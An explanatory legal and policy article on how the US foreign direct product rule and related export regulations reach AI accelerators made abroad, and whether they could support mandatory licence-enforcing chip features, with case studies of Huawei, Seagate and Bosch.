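# The US foreign direct product rule as a legal basis for mandatory licence-enforcing features on AI chips worldwide

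## Export controls, AI chips and features that enforce a licence

The foreign direct product rule extends US export regulations to certain goods made outside the United States with US technology, software or equipment. It matters for artificial intelligence because factories in Taiwan that depend on US inputs produce nearly all the leading accelerators, the chips used to train and run AI models. A government that can regulate these chips wherever they go can decide who may buy them. Some proposals go further and would require every chip to have a built-in check that stops it working when its permission lapses. Whether US law allows this is unsettled and depends largely on how export licensing works.

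### Licences and what they attach to

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues licences for most goods and technology other than arms. Its powers rest mainly on the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) of 2018, and its rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), at 15 CFR parts 730 to 774. The EAR cover dual-use items, which have civil uses as well as uses related to the military, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction, according to the definition that CustomsMobile reproduces from the regulations. They also cover purely civilian goods and some purely military ones that the State Department's arms rules leave out, so their usual name, the "dual-use" rules, is too narrow.

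An item is "subject to the EAR" if BIS has jurisdiction to regulate it. Under BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the regulations, this includes everything inside the United States and everything of US origin, wherever it now is. It also includes foreign-made goods whose controlled US content exceeds a set share of their value, usually 25%, or 10% for a few sanctioned countries. The foreign direct product rule adds certain foreign-made "direct products" of US technology, software or plant. An item subject to the EAR does not necessarily need a licence, and Part 734 warns that the term "should not be confused with licensing or other requirements" elsewhere in the regulations. For example, a desk lamp made in Ohio is subject to the EAR, but its maker can ship it to most of the world without a licence.

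Whether a licence is needed depends on the item, its destination, its recipient and its intended use. BIS classifies items using the Commerce Control List, which gives each controlled item an export control classification number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips fall under ECCN 3A090 and the computers that contain them under 4A090. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list, like the lamp, get the catch-all label EAR99. The Entity List names foreign organisations to which exports need a licence.

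The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) can require a licence for exports, reexports and in-country transfers. An export is a shipment out of the United States. A reexport is a shipment of an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another, so sending a chip straight from a Taiwanese factory to Malaysia can count as a reexport even if the chip has never been in the United States. An in-country transfer is a change of user or use within one foreign country, for example when the Malaysian buyer sells the chip to someone else in Malaysia. Routing goods through a third country doesn't change the licence requirement, because the shipment is treated as going to its final destination.

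A chip that stays in the same data centre, with the same user and the same use, does none of these things, which is one reason licence conditions matter so much to anyone who wants continuing control over it. A licence condition is an obligation that BIS attaches to an approval, or that an exporter must meet to use one of the standing exceptions from licensing. In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved the export of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each to Humain of Saudi Arabia and G42 of the United Arab Emirates (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). The approvals required both companies to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" that continue after the chips are shipped, and BIS was to monitor compliance.

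Compliance with export controls is hard to monitor. BIS officials can make checks abroad, both before licensing and after delivery, but they are to follow the host country's laws as far as possible. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes how easily a buyer can defeat such checks. In one reported case, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then sent them to China. Setting up a shell company takes hours or days and a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it and add it to the Entity List. A June 2026 letter from the Senate Banking Committee listed federal allegations in later, larger cases, including exports and attempted exports of $160 million in Nvidia's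 H100 and H200 chips, and $510 million in diverted servers. These allegations cover only what investigators noticed.

### From design to data centre

US firms such as Nvidia and AMD design most of the leading accelerators, using design software that comes mostly from US companies. Contract manufacturers make the chips, in most cases Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), whose plants in Taiwan use machines from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. The memory beside the processor comes largely from South Korea. Other companies build the finished chips into servers and ship those to data centres around the world.

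An AI chip may never enter the United States, even though US work goes into nearly every step of producing it. The foreign direct product rule gives the US jurisdiction over such a chip on the basis of that work, if the chip and its destination meet the rule's tests. The US may lose this leverage if it uses the rule heavily. CNAS warned in 2024 that blanket controls give foreign firms a reason to remove US companies from their supply chains. Each firm that does so puts some future chips outside the rule's scope.

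### Features that report and features that stop the chip

Engineers and policy researchers have proposed several ways to build compliance into chips. The term "hardware-enabled mechanisms" is often used both for features that report a chip's location and for features that stop it from running, although the two are very different.

Location verification only reports on where a chip is. In the version CNAS described, servers in known places send the chip a short message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip can be no farther away than light travels in half the round-trip time. If a server in Singapore receives a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, which rules out Hainan and the Chinese mainland. Slow networks can make a chip look farther away than it is but never closer, so they can cause false alarms but not false clearances.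 If someone extracts the chip's secret key and uses it to reply from another machine, however, the timing no longer shows how far away the chip is.

This kind of feature exists in 2026, in a fairly weak form. Nvidia's version, Fleet Intelligence, began as a general monitoring tool. When Nvidia described it in December 2025, customers could choose to install it, and it could read data from the chips but not change how they ran. It judges location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that rent out its chips) outside the United States, so that they can verify the identity and location of their hardware for BIS audits. The company said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre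 chips. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the announcement came a day before chief executive Jensen Huang was to face Congress over reports of advanced chips reaching China, and cites Bloomberg's description of it as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

The requirement is a supplier's term of business, which Nvidia can change, and the announcement limits it to one class of customer. The tool also provides weaker evidence about older chips. Converge Digest reported in 2026 that Fleet Intelligence runs on the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but that attestation, a cryptographic proof of the chip's identity, works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H100 and H200 chips in the $160 million smuggling allegations are Hopper chips. Better methods are probably within reach. *Why America Needs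 the Chip Security Act*, an advocacy page from the Center for AI Safety, cites working prototypes of ping-based verification on Nvidia hardware. The bill it supports would accept on-site audits as an alternative. Congress was negotiating that bill as part of the annual defence bill when *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) discussed it in November.

Under offline licensing, the regulator or its agent issues a digital licence for a certain amount of computation. The chip uses up the licence as it works, then slows down or switches off until its owner obtains another. This licence is a piece of data on the chip and is separate from the export licence that BIS grants to a seller, though the proposals would link the two. A smuggled chip would slow down or switch off once its last licence ran out, without anyone having to find it.

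The most concrete plan is a minimal design in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (April 2024), which a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update. The paper estimated that existing chips could support the design within a year if they had three fairly common security features. Firmware verification makes the chip reject low-level software that its maker has not approved. Rollback protection prevents the owner from reinstalling an older version that lacks the check. Secure non-volatile memory keeps a record of used licences, even after a power cut. The design could be broken, but an attack might need expensive equipment and would be hard to repeat reliably across thousands of chips. That is a sensible standard for export control, where the danger is a data centre full of smuggled chips rather than one cracked chip in a laboratory. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) took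 the same view of a similar scheme, in which chips need periodic authorisation from the compute provider. It argued that firmware features would reduce the expected number of smuggled chips that work, and would supplement export controls without replacing them. CNAS was more guarded, and held that existing commercial security needed significant hardening before it could withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip.

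Nvidia has not announced anything like the firmware design in the more than two years since it appeared, and has denied that its chips have the basic capability the design needs. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling* quotes the company telling Reuters that no feature in its chips lets Nvidia or a remote actor disable them: "There is no kill switch". The 2024 papers are therefore design studies. Since then, Nvidia has put only monitoring features into service.

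A periodic signature scheme can also stop a chip, but it changes who makes that decision and whom it affects. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed one in his January 2025 essay *d/acc*, which considers what regulation he would support if dangerous AI might be only five years away. His first choice was legal liability. If something "more muscular" proved necessary, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by roughly 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment, to give people time to prepare. Industrial-scale AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that lets it keep running only if it receives weekly signatures from all three of a set of major international bodies, at least one of them with no military affiliation. Buterin did not name the bodies, and he excluded consumer hardware.

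A digital signature is a piece of data that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. In Buterin's scheme the signatures are independent of the device. The signers would in effect approve the statement that chips may run this week, with no serial number, owner or country in it. Every chip would hold the same public keys and accept the same message, and any owner could copy the signatures once they were released. The signers therefore could not shut down only one country's data centres. Buterin added that chips could also demand a cryptographic proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, presumably so that the signers could not give them privately to a favoured user. Because all three must sign, any one of them could halt every chip by not signing, whether by choice or because of a long enough technical failure.

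Buterin counted this all-or-nothing property among the scheme's benefits, because legal orders to shut down tend to acquire exemptions, above all for militaries, and a hardware mechanism makes exemptions difficult. He also contrasted the idea with export controls, which in his account rest on trusting one's own side and distrusting the other, and argued that limits, if they must come, should bind everyone equally. A treaty could have the same aim. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of AI training, with verification to make up for the lack of trust between them. The direct product rule is already in force, while no such treaty is, which explains the interest in using the rule to require the mechanism, even though the rule distinguishes between countries and the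 mechanism is meant to treat them alike. Buterin thought a hardware pause could only be a stopgap, since what needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

### Reach, licence, feature

Using US export law to put such features on chips worldwide raises three questions: whether the chip is subject to the EAR, whether the particular shipment needs a licence, and whether a rule or licence may require the chip to contain the feature.

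In a 2024 paper, CNAS blurred the distinction between the chips that US export rules cover and the shipments that need a licence. It wrote that licensing requirements applied to all shipments of AI chips above certain performance levels if the chips were made with US components or tools. But in the same paper it described the October 2023 controls as extending the licence requirement beyond China to dozens of additional countries, which means that some shipments did not need a licence.

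Suppose a Taiwanese factory makes two accelerators in class 3A090, and one goes to Tokyo and the other to Shanghai. The advanced computing provision of the direct product rule applies to chips of this class "destined to any location worldwide", so both are subject to the EAR if the factory used the specified US technology or equipment. The licence requirements are in a different part of the regulations, which BIS can rewrite without changing the direct product rule. If that part requires no licence for Tokyo, the seller can ship the chip without contacting BIS, and BIS has no approval to which it could attach a condition. If it requires a licence for Shanghai, BIS can refuse the application or approve it with conditions. Someone would still have to show that the statute lets BIS impose a condition that the chip must stop unless three bodies sign every week.

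BIS attached security and reporting duties to the sales it approved to Humain and G42, but these duties do not dictate how a chip works. BIS came closer to doing that in October 2023, when it invited proposals for technical features that would limit the training of large AI models and suggested that chips with such features might be exempt from the controls. CNAS built on this and recommended that the Commerce Department promise to exempt suitably equipped hardware from new restrictions. Under either approach, a manufacturer could fit the feature or leave it out and apply for a licence in the ordinary way. A worldwide mandate would remove that choice and would need a firmer legal basis than an offer of exemption.

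## How the rule reaches an accelerator made in Taiwan

US jurisdiction over an AI chip that has never been in the United States usually rests on 15 CFR 734.9, a section of the EAR. The section contains several direct product provisions, written at different times for different targets. Paragraph (h), the advanced computing provision, covers AI chips and is far broader than the original direct product rule.

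### From a Cold War rule to section 734.9

The US government adopted the first direct product rule in 1959. Teter's *Out of Control* (2026), a comment in the *Chicago Journal of International Law*, describes it as a narrow measure with three limits. The rule covered only finished products that the government considered a security risk. They also had to come directly from controlled US technology, or from a plant that used such technology, and be going to particular countries. For about sixty years the rule applied mainly to military goods and satellites and caused little controversy.

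The national security provision, 734.9(b), still has this form. In BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, the agency's copy of the section as it stood in late 2024, it applies only to items that are controlled for national security reasons and are going to certain groups of countries. It would not cover a modern accelerator, because BIS controls chips in class 3A090 for regional stability instead.

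BIS made the big change in 2020, when it wrote a provision for the Chinese company Huawei that dropped the limit on the finished product. The provision covered items made with listed US inputs if Huawei was involved in the transaction. According to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*, BIS extended this approach in 2022 to Chinese organisations allegedly involved in advanced computing and weapons of mass destruction, and announced provisions for Russia and Belarus less than a day after Russian forces crossed into Ukraine. In October 2022 BIS added the advanced computing provision, at first for chips going to China. In December 2024 it added provisions on chipmaking in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

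BIS wrote almost all of the foreign direct product rule itself, but the Iran provision is an exception. In 2024 Congress passed a statute that made certain foreign-made items subject to the EAR if they were going to Iran, and BIS revised section 734.9(j) to match, as its Federal Register notice explains.

In February 2022, BIS reorganised the direct product rules, which made the separation between jurisdiction and licensing clearer. The rules had been split between a list of general prohibitions and a footnote to the Entity List. BIS moved them into part 734, which defines the scope of the EAR, and moved the licence requirements for listed companies to a different section. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2022), moving the rules would make clear that their purpose is to determine whether a foreign-made item is subject to the EAR.

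### What the chip has to be

A foreign-made item comes under 734.9(h) if it meets both a product scope and a destination scope. The product scope depends on what the item is and how it was made.

The items are chips in ECCN 3A090, computers in 4A090, and the technology for developing or producing either. The provision also names several paragraphs ending in ".z", which cover chips and computers that meet the performance criteria of 3A090 or 4A090 but have a different primary classification, often because they contain encryption.

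Class 3A090 depends mainly on total processing performance, or TPP. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote the entry in October 2023 and divided it into paragraph .a, for the most powerful chips, and paragraph .b, for a weaker band. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the operation)

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is most of what a chip does when it trains or runs a neural network. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers count this as two operations. One can therefore take the figure in trillions of operations per second from a data sheet and multiply it by the bit length. The formula uses the ordinary, "dense" speed, not the higher speed that data sheets often advertise for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips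 some of the zeros.

The SXM version of Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The TPP is the same for 16-bit operations, because the chip performs half as many per second but each counts for twice as many bits. This is more than three times the main 3A090.a threshold of 4,800.

A chip also falls under paragraph .a if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. This second test stops designers from escaping the control by selling many small chips in place of one large one. The H100 measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4.

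Chipmakers can deliberately design weaker products that fall below the thresholds. After the 2023 rule, Nvidia offered Chinese customers the H20, which performs about 296 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second on a chip of the same size. That gives it a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9. Paragraph .b begins at a TPP of 2,400 for chips of that density, so the H20 fell just outside 3A090. Any requirement that relied on 734.9(h) would not cover such chips either, unless BIS lowered the thresholds.

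### How US inputs bring a chip in

A product can meet the other half of the product scope in two ways. BIS adopted the wording for both in its *AI Diffusion Rule* (January 2025).

Under the technology route, the chip must be the "direct product" of technology or software that is subject to the EAR and has one of the listed ECCNs. A direct product is the immediate result of using the technology. For example, the design files for an H100 are technology for producing a 3A090 chip. Nvidia developed them in the United States, and TSMC uses them to make the chip.

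Under the plant route, a chip qualifies if it comes from a plant outside the United States and either the whole plant or any "major component" of it is the direct product of listed US-origin technology or software. BIS defines a major component as equipment that is essential to production, "including testing 'equipment'". One essential machine that is the direct product of such technology or software is enough, even if the machine was built in Europe or Asia and the chip contains nothing American.

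The list of qualifying technology and software grew from 19 ECCNs in the text of late 2024 to 27 in the text of January 2025. It covers electronics, computers, telecommunications and information security, and includes some fairly ordinary technology that BIS otherwise controls only lightly. Teter compares the effect to contamination and concludes that the input test does little to limit the rule. That seems right for advanced chips. To take its products outside the plant route, a manufacturer would have to remove every essential machine, including testers, that is a direct product of the listed technology or software.

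Because of the word "direct", the provision covers a chip made by a machine that US technology produced, but not whatever the chip is later used to produce. BIS tried to add that further step in January 2025 with 734.9(l), which treated advanced chips as the equipment of a plant and a trained AI model as the plant's product. BIS never enforced 734.9(l), and in November 2026 it removed the classification for model weights on which that paragraph depended.

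A buyer can't tell from inspecting a chip whether a direct product provision could apply to it. The EAR therefore include a model certificate in which a supplier states that an item would be subject to the EAR if a later transaction met the terms of such a provision. The certificate is voluntary, and BIS warns companies not to rely on it as their only check. Buyers of accelerators can usually tell without a certificate, because so few factories can make these chips.

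### Why the share of US content does not matter

People sometimes confuse the foreign direct product rule with another EAR rule for foreign-made goods, which BIS's *15 CFR Part 734* sets out separately in section 734.4, "De minimis U.S. content". That rule depends on how much of a product's value is controlled US content, with the threshold usually set at 25%. Content counts as controlled only if it would itself need a licence for the country concerned.

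Suppose a European company sells an accelerator card for $20,000, and the only controlled US-origin part in it costs $1,000. The US share is 5%, so the card is well within the de minimis limit. Section 734.9(h) can still cover the card's main chip if a plant with US machines made it, because factory machines don't count as content and the direct product rule has no minimum share. Conversely, a computer assembled from expensive US parts in a factory with no listed US equipment could exceed the de minimis limit without being a direct product of anything on the list.

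Failing either test alone brings a product under US jurisdiction. Designers who wanted to avoid a US mandate could replace the American parts in their products fairly easily, but this would achieve little while plants like TSMC's still made their chips.

BIS has also removed the de minimis limit for one control, the November 2026 control on certain data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that this control has a "see-through" effect, meaning that a covered US-origin item remains covered inside a foreign product, however small its share of the product's value.

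### Where the chip is going

Until January 2025, 734.9(h) applied only if there was "knowledge" that the item was going to a country in Country Group D:1, D:4 or D:5, or, anywhere in the world, to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS lists countries in D:1 for national security concerns, in D:4 for missile technology concerns, and in D:5 if they are under a US arms embargo, as China is. The provision excluded countries that were also in groups A:5 or A:6, which contain US allies and partners. "Knowledge" under the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller could not avoid the rule by declining to ask.

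Section 734.9(h) therefore covered an H100 sent from Taiwan to Shanghai in 2024, but not an identical one sent to a German carmaker. BIS had no jurisdiction under this provision over the chip going to Germany, and would have had to change the rule before setting any conditions for it.

The January 2025 rule replaced the country groups with "any location worldwide", so the provision applied to every foreign-produced item within its product scope regardless of destination, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025). The provision also covers chips that will become part of a larger product, unless that product is in the catch-all class EAR99.

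Even then, some chips were subject to the EAR without needing a licence for every destination. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), the new worldwide licence requirement applied to chips in 3A090.a. The widened provision made the weaker chips in 3A090.b subject to the EAR everywhere, but they needed a licence only for the D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries, with the usual exclusions.

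Another clause covers technology, such as design files, that a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country has developed for producing a chip or the masks that print one. If a Chinese company uses listed US software to design a 3A090 chip and sends the files to a foundry in Taiwan, the files can be subject to the EAR before the foundry has made anything.

In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the January rule, and the interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally rescinded most of it but kept the worldwide destination scope. Morrison Foerster calls this combination "a major development", and it is probably the most important part of the November rule for a worldwide chip mandate. BIS gave up the requirement to get a licence for every country but kept jurisdiction over the chips, so it could bring back a wider licence requirement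 without extending its jurisdiction again.

Unlike the Huawei provision, which applies to nearly any product but only to particular companies, 734.9(h) applies to particular products sent to nearly any destination. Teter's main complaint, that the Entity List provisions cover harmless goods such as old tablets and cars, has little force against a rule limited to powerful AI chips. The weak point of 734.9(h) is that since 2025 it has covered a sale between a Taiwanese manufacturer and a German buyer even when the United States has no concerns about either country and no US person takes part.

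### Four chips and three destinations

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (November 2026) requires a licence for 3A090 chips going to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, apart from the excluded allies and partners. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are in D:4, which is why Humain and G42 needed approval. The rule extends the requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because, according to BIS, they present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Shipments to those five countries need no licence if the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and BIS receives certain reports.

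The table assumes that each chip has the performance of an H100 and is going to a local company that has no foreign parent, is not on the Entity List and will not rent computing power to Chinese customers.

| Chip | Subject to the EAR? | Licence for Germany? | Licence for Malaysia? | Licence for China? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US design, made in Taiwan | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| European design, made in Taiwan with US software and tools | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
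| Chinese design, made in China on US tools | Yes | Not under the advanced computing controls | Yes | Yes, even for delivery within China |
| Any design, made with no listed US input | No, unless it has enough US content or enters the United States | No | No | No |

**The US design** meets the product scope by both routes, because TSMC works from Nvidia's design files and uses US machines.

The German answer would change if the buyer were the Frankfurt subsidiary of a Chinese company. The seller would then need a licence, because the control depends on where the parent company is headquartered. BIS confirmed this in guidance described in Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The requirement dated from November 2023, but confusion over the AI Diffusion Rule had left exporters unsure whether it still applied.

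The other change is a new licence requirement based on how the buyer uses the chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, describes the requirement as applying anywhere in the world if a party knows that the chips will go into a data centre providing more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. At 15,832 TPP each, 758 H100s would exceed that threshold. A German data centre could therefore need a licence because of its customers. Morrison Foerster notes that the control also applies when a data centre later changes its use, even if its present owner had no part in the original sale.

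In the Malaysian case in the table, the seller needs a licence, but it would not need one if the recipient were a US cloud company with a data centre there. This exclusion probably covers a lot of chips. Because these shipments need no licence, BIS could not require a chip feature through individual licences, though it could try to make one a condition of the exclusion.

Shipping the accelerator to China plainly requires a licence, but BIS can grant one. In January 2026 BIS moved applications for chips of the H200's class from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. One of the conditions in the Federal Register caps shipments to China and Macau at 50% of the volume of the same product that US customers receive for use in the United States.

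The same answers apply to the European design. US design software satisfies the technology route only if it has one of the listed classifications, and American origin alone is not enough. But the plant route already covers a chip from TSMC, so the chip would still be subject to the EAR if its designer switched to European software.

**Chinese-designed chips made in China** are where the rule's text differs most from what happens in practice. Section 734.9(h) does not exempt a plant in China or a chip that never leaves the country. If the plant depends on listed US equipment and the chip is fast enough, the chip is subject to the EAR, and a delivery from a factory in Shanghai to a data centre in Beijing is an in-country transfer that needs US government permission. A sale to a Malaysian company also needs permission.

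The advanced computing controls do not require a licence to sell this chip to an ordinary German buyer, but other parts of the EAR may forbid the sale if the maker is on the Entity List or if someone broke US export rules in producing the chip. The regulations' requirements for Chinese companies are the same whether or not those companies comply.

**The chip with no listed US input** is outside the direct product rule, and none of the three shipments needs a US licence. At the leading edge, such a chip is still close to hypothetical because very little US equipment is enough to satisfy the plant route. But this case matters most in the long run, because a country that could make such chips in large numbers could ignore a US mandate without breaking US law.

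### When the factory must assume the worst

All of these answers depend on someone classifying the chip correctly. A foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, may have hundreds of customers, and some of them have good reason to describe an AI accelerator as something else. In January 2025 BIS responded with a presumption in its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

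The presumption applies to foundries and to the companies that package and test their chips. Roughly, these companies must presume that any logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process falls under 3A090.a and that its designer intends it for data centres. The presumed data-centre use matters because Notified Advanced Computing, a licence exception for less sensitive 3A090 chips, excludes data-centre chips that meet the 3A090.a thresholds.

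Many phone and networking chips come from these processes too, so BIS provided three ways to overcome the presumption. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, an article in the South Korean newspaper *Electronic Times*, sets them out:

- The designer has approved or authorised status under the US rules.
- The foundry itself verifies that the chip is not an advanced AI chip.
- A packaging company approved by the US government packages the chip and verifies that it has fewer transistors than the limit, which is normally 30 billion.

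Counting transistors is a crude but practical test, since a packager can apply it without knowing what the chip is for. An H100 has about 80 billion transistors. Smaller designers without approved status relied mostly on verification by the foundry or packager, according to 이. Six of the 24 approved packagers, including Samsung Electronics, are South Korean.

The November 2026 rule removed both kinds of verification for any designer that is in a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country of concern or one of the five newly added countries, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one. Such a designer can now overcome the presumption only by having approved or authorised status.

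A start-up in Singapore might design a networking chip with 12 billion transistors and have it made in Taiwan on an advanced process. Before November 2026, an approved packager could confirm the transistor count and ship the chip to Singapore without a licence. Now, unless the start-up obtains the necessary status, the foundry and packager must treat the chip as a data-centre accelerator, even though it has less than half the permitted number of transistors, and sending it to Singapore would need a licence.

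According to 이, BIS made the change because it worried that Chinese investors would set up front companies in Southeast Asia, divide an AI processor into pieces that were each below the transistor limit, and order the pieces from foundries in South Korea or Taiwan. Counting the transistors in each piece separately would not reveal the plan. The change burdens honest designers in the same countries, and 이 reports concern that South Korean foundries and packagers will lose business from them.

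The presumption deals only with classification. It doesn't extend US jurisdiction to a plant with no listed US inputs, and a chip that a foundry must treat as 3A090.a still needs no licence to go to an ordinary buyer in Germany. But it gives BIS influence unusually early, because a designer in Singapore or Malaysia now has a strong reason to seek US approval before placing an order. A government that wanted a feature in the silicon would have to act at about that point, since nobody can add circuits to a finished chip.

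## Huawei, Seagate and Ascend: whether companies abroad comply

BIS cannot search a factory in Taiwan or seize a chip there, so its rules on foreign-made goods work only if companies abroad follow them. Most large chipmakers have done so since 2020. The main test has been Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment that also designs Ascend, China's best-known series of AI accelerators.

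### The two Huawei rules of 2020

BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. Anyone sending it an item subject to the EAR then needed a licence, but most chips made abroad were not subject to the EAR, and TSMC kept making Huawei's processors.

On 15 May 2020 BIS brought some of those chips under the EAR. The new provision covered chip designs that Huawei produced with listed US software or technology, and chips that foreign plants made from Huawei's designs using listed US equipment. It did not cover other companies' designs, so MediaTek, a Taiwanese designer, could sell Huawei a standard phone processor without a US licence, even if TSMC had made it with the same equipment.

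The second version, of 17 August 2020, dropped the condition that Huawei had designed the product. Any product that qualified by the technology route or the plant route now came under the EAR if the seller knew that Huawei was a party to the transaction, whether as buyer, intermediary or end user. BIS's *Order Relating to Seagate Technology LLC and Seagate Singapore International Headquarters* attributes the change to public comments. These had pointed out ways Huawei might still be getting goods made with US technology, which was unfair to companies whose similar goods BIS already controlled.

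The August version reached nearly any chip because it applied regardless of what the chip could do, and almost every chip plant has at least one machine made with listed US technology. The list includes ECCN 3E991, which covers technology for fairly ordinary manufacturing and test equipment. The rule was not a complete ban, because BIS reviews licence applications case by case if the goods support telecoms systems below the 5G level, according to BIS's *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026).

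Numbered footnotes on the Entity List mark companies that are subject to a special direct product provision. Footnote 1 marks Huawei and its listed affiliates, more than 150 in all. Footnote 4, added in October 2022, marks Chinese organisations that BIS associates with advanced computing. Footnote 5, added in December 2024, restricts chipmaking equipment for certain Chinese chip companies. A listed company with no footnote can still buy many foreign-made goods freely, because those goods are outside the EAR.

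TSMC complied quickly. It said in July 2020 that it had taken no new orders from Huawei since 15 May and would stop shipping to the company after 14 September, when a grace period for chips already in production ended. Huawei was then its second-largest customer. But other customers wanted the capacity, and TSMC's revenue still rose by about a quarter that year, so its compliance is only modest evidence of what it would do if complying were expensive.

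Other foreign firms behaved similarly. BIS's Seagate order collects their public statements from autumn 2020. STMicroelectronics, a European chipmaker, stopped shipping to Huawei on 15 September, and SK Hynix of South Korea asked for a licence. A Japanese newspaper reported that Sony, Kioxia and other Japanese companies were looking for sales to replace those to Huawei. This was more than two years before BIS imposed its first large penalty under the August rule.

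### Seagate's hard drives

Only three companies in the world could make hard disk drives, and two of them stopped selling to Huawei. The third was Seagate, which had plants in China, Northern Ireland, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and the United States. It kept selling for another year. BIS's order explains why the drives needed a licence:

1. A toolmaker, which the order calls Company One, used US-origin technology in class 3E991 to make a laser-based inspection system.
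2. The inspection system, in class 3B992, was therefore a direct product of listed US technology.
3. Seagate used the system to find tiny pits, bumps and particles on the surfaces of its disks. BIS regards any listed equipment "involved in any of the production stages" as essential, so the system was a major component of the plant.
4. The drives from that plant came under the EAR once a listed Huawei company was a party to the sale.

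The same reasoning applied to another supplier's machines, which etched and coated parts of the drives' read-write heads. BIS did not have to show that a drive contained anything American or had a military use.

Seagate thought it had to consider only the last stage of its manufacturing process, but BIS said it had to consider every stage. In September 2020 Seagate's chief financial officer told a conference that he saw no "particular restriction" on supplying Huawei. The maker of the etching and coating machines warned Seagate in January 2021 that products made with them might need a licence, but Seagate continued to ship. As late as October 2022 Seagate stated in a securities filing that it had complied with the law, and it told BIS that the drives were not subject to the EAR, according to Export Compliance Daily. Six months later it admitted the conduct and settled, so no judge decided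 which reading was correct. BIS's reading was probably the better one, since the rule's definition of a major component expressly includes testing equipment.

In all, Seagate sold Huawei about 7.4 million drives for $1.1 billion. The business had become more valuable because Seagate's rivals complied with the rule. A Huawei executive put the company's purchases at over $600 million in 2020, up from less than $400 million in 2019. The settlement required Seagate to pay $300 million in instalments until 2028 and to complete three audits. BIS (2023) estimated that the penalty was more than twice Seagate's net profit on the sales.

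The Seagate case shows how far back along a production line BIS will look. It is weaker evidence about foreign companies because, although Seagate's parent is Irish, its main US company is in California, well within reach of US enforcement.

### Bosch and its suppliers

Robert Bosch, a German engineering group, is a better test. In June 2026 it admitted to 109 violations in selling Huawei about $72 million of sensors and car software between 2020 and 2024. Bosch had made most of the sensor models in Germany, using silicon-deposition machines that came from another non-US company but were direct products of listed US technology. The software came under the rule because Bosch tested every new release on foreign-made microcontrollers that were also direct products.

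Bosch seems to have misunderstood the rule rather than defied it. In August 2020 a compliance employee in Germany told the sensor business that the rule would not affect products with less than 25% US content and no listed US parts. The employee had confused the direct product rule with the de minimis rule, and Bosch relied on the advice for four years. Its US export compliance team consisted mainly of two people, one of whom worked on export controls only part-time.

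Other companies outside the United States understood the rule and tried to get Bosch to follow it. In September 2020 a contractor that assembled and tested Bosch's chips asked whether any of them would reach Huawei, and warned Bosch to assume that such transfers might be illegal. The maker of the silicon machines asked for a written assurance in February 2021. In 2023 a prospective supplier told Bosch that Bosch could not sell Huawei anything containing the supplier's chips without permission, and cited the Seagate penalty. The head of Bosch's sensor business replied that this made the prospective supplier unsuitable.

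Private companies therefore pass the rule on to each other through contracts, even when neither party is American. These contracts depend on the people who sign them understanding what they are certifying. Bosch employees repeatedly certified that they would not supply any "footnote 1" company, and later said they had not known Huawei was one.

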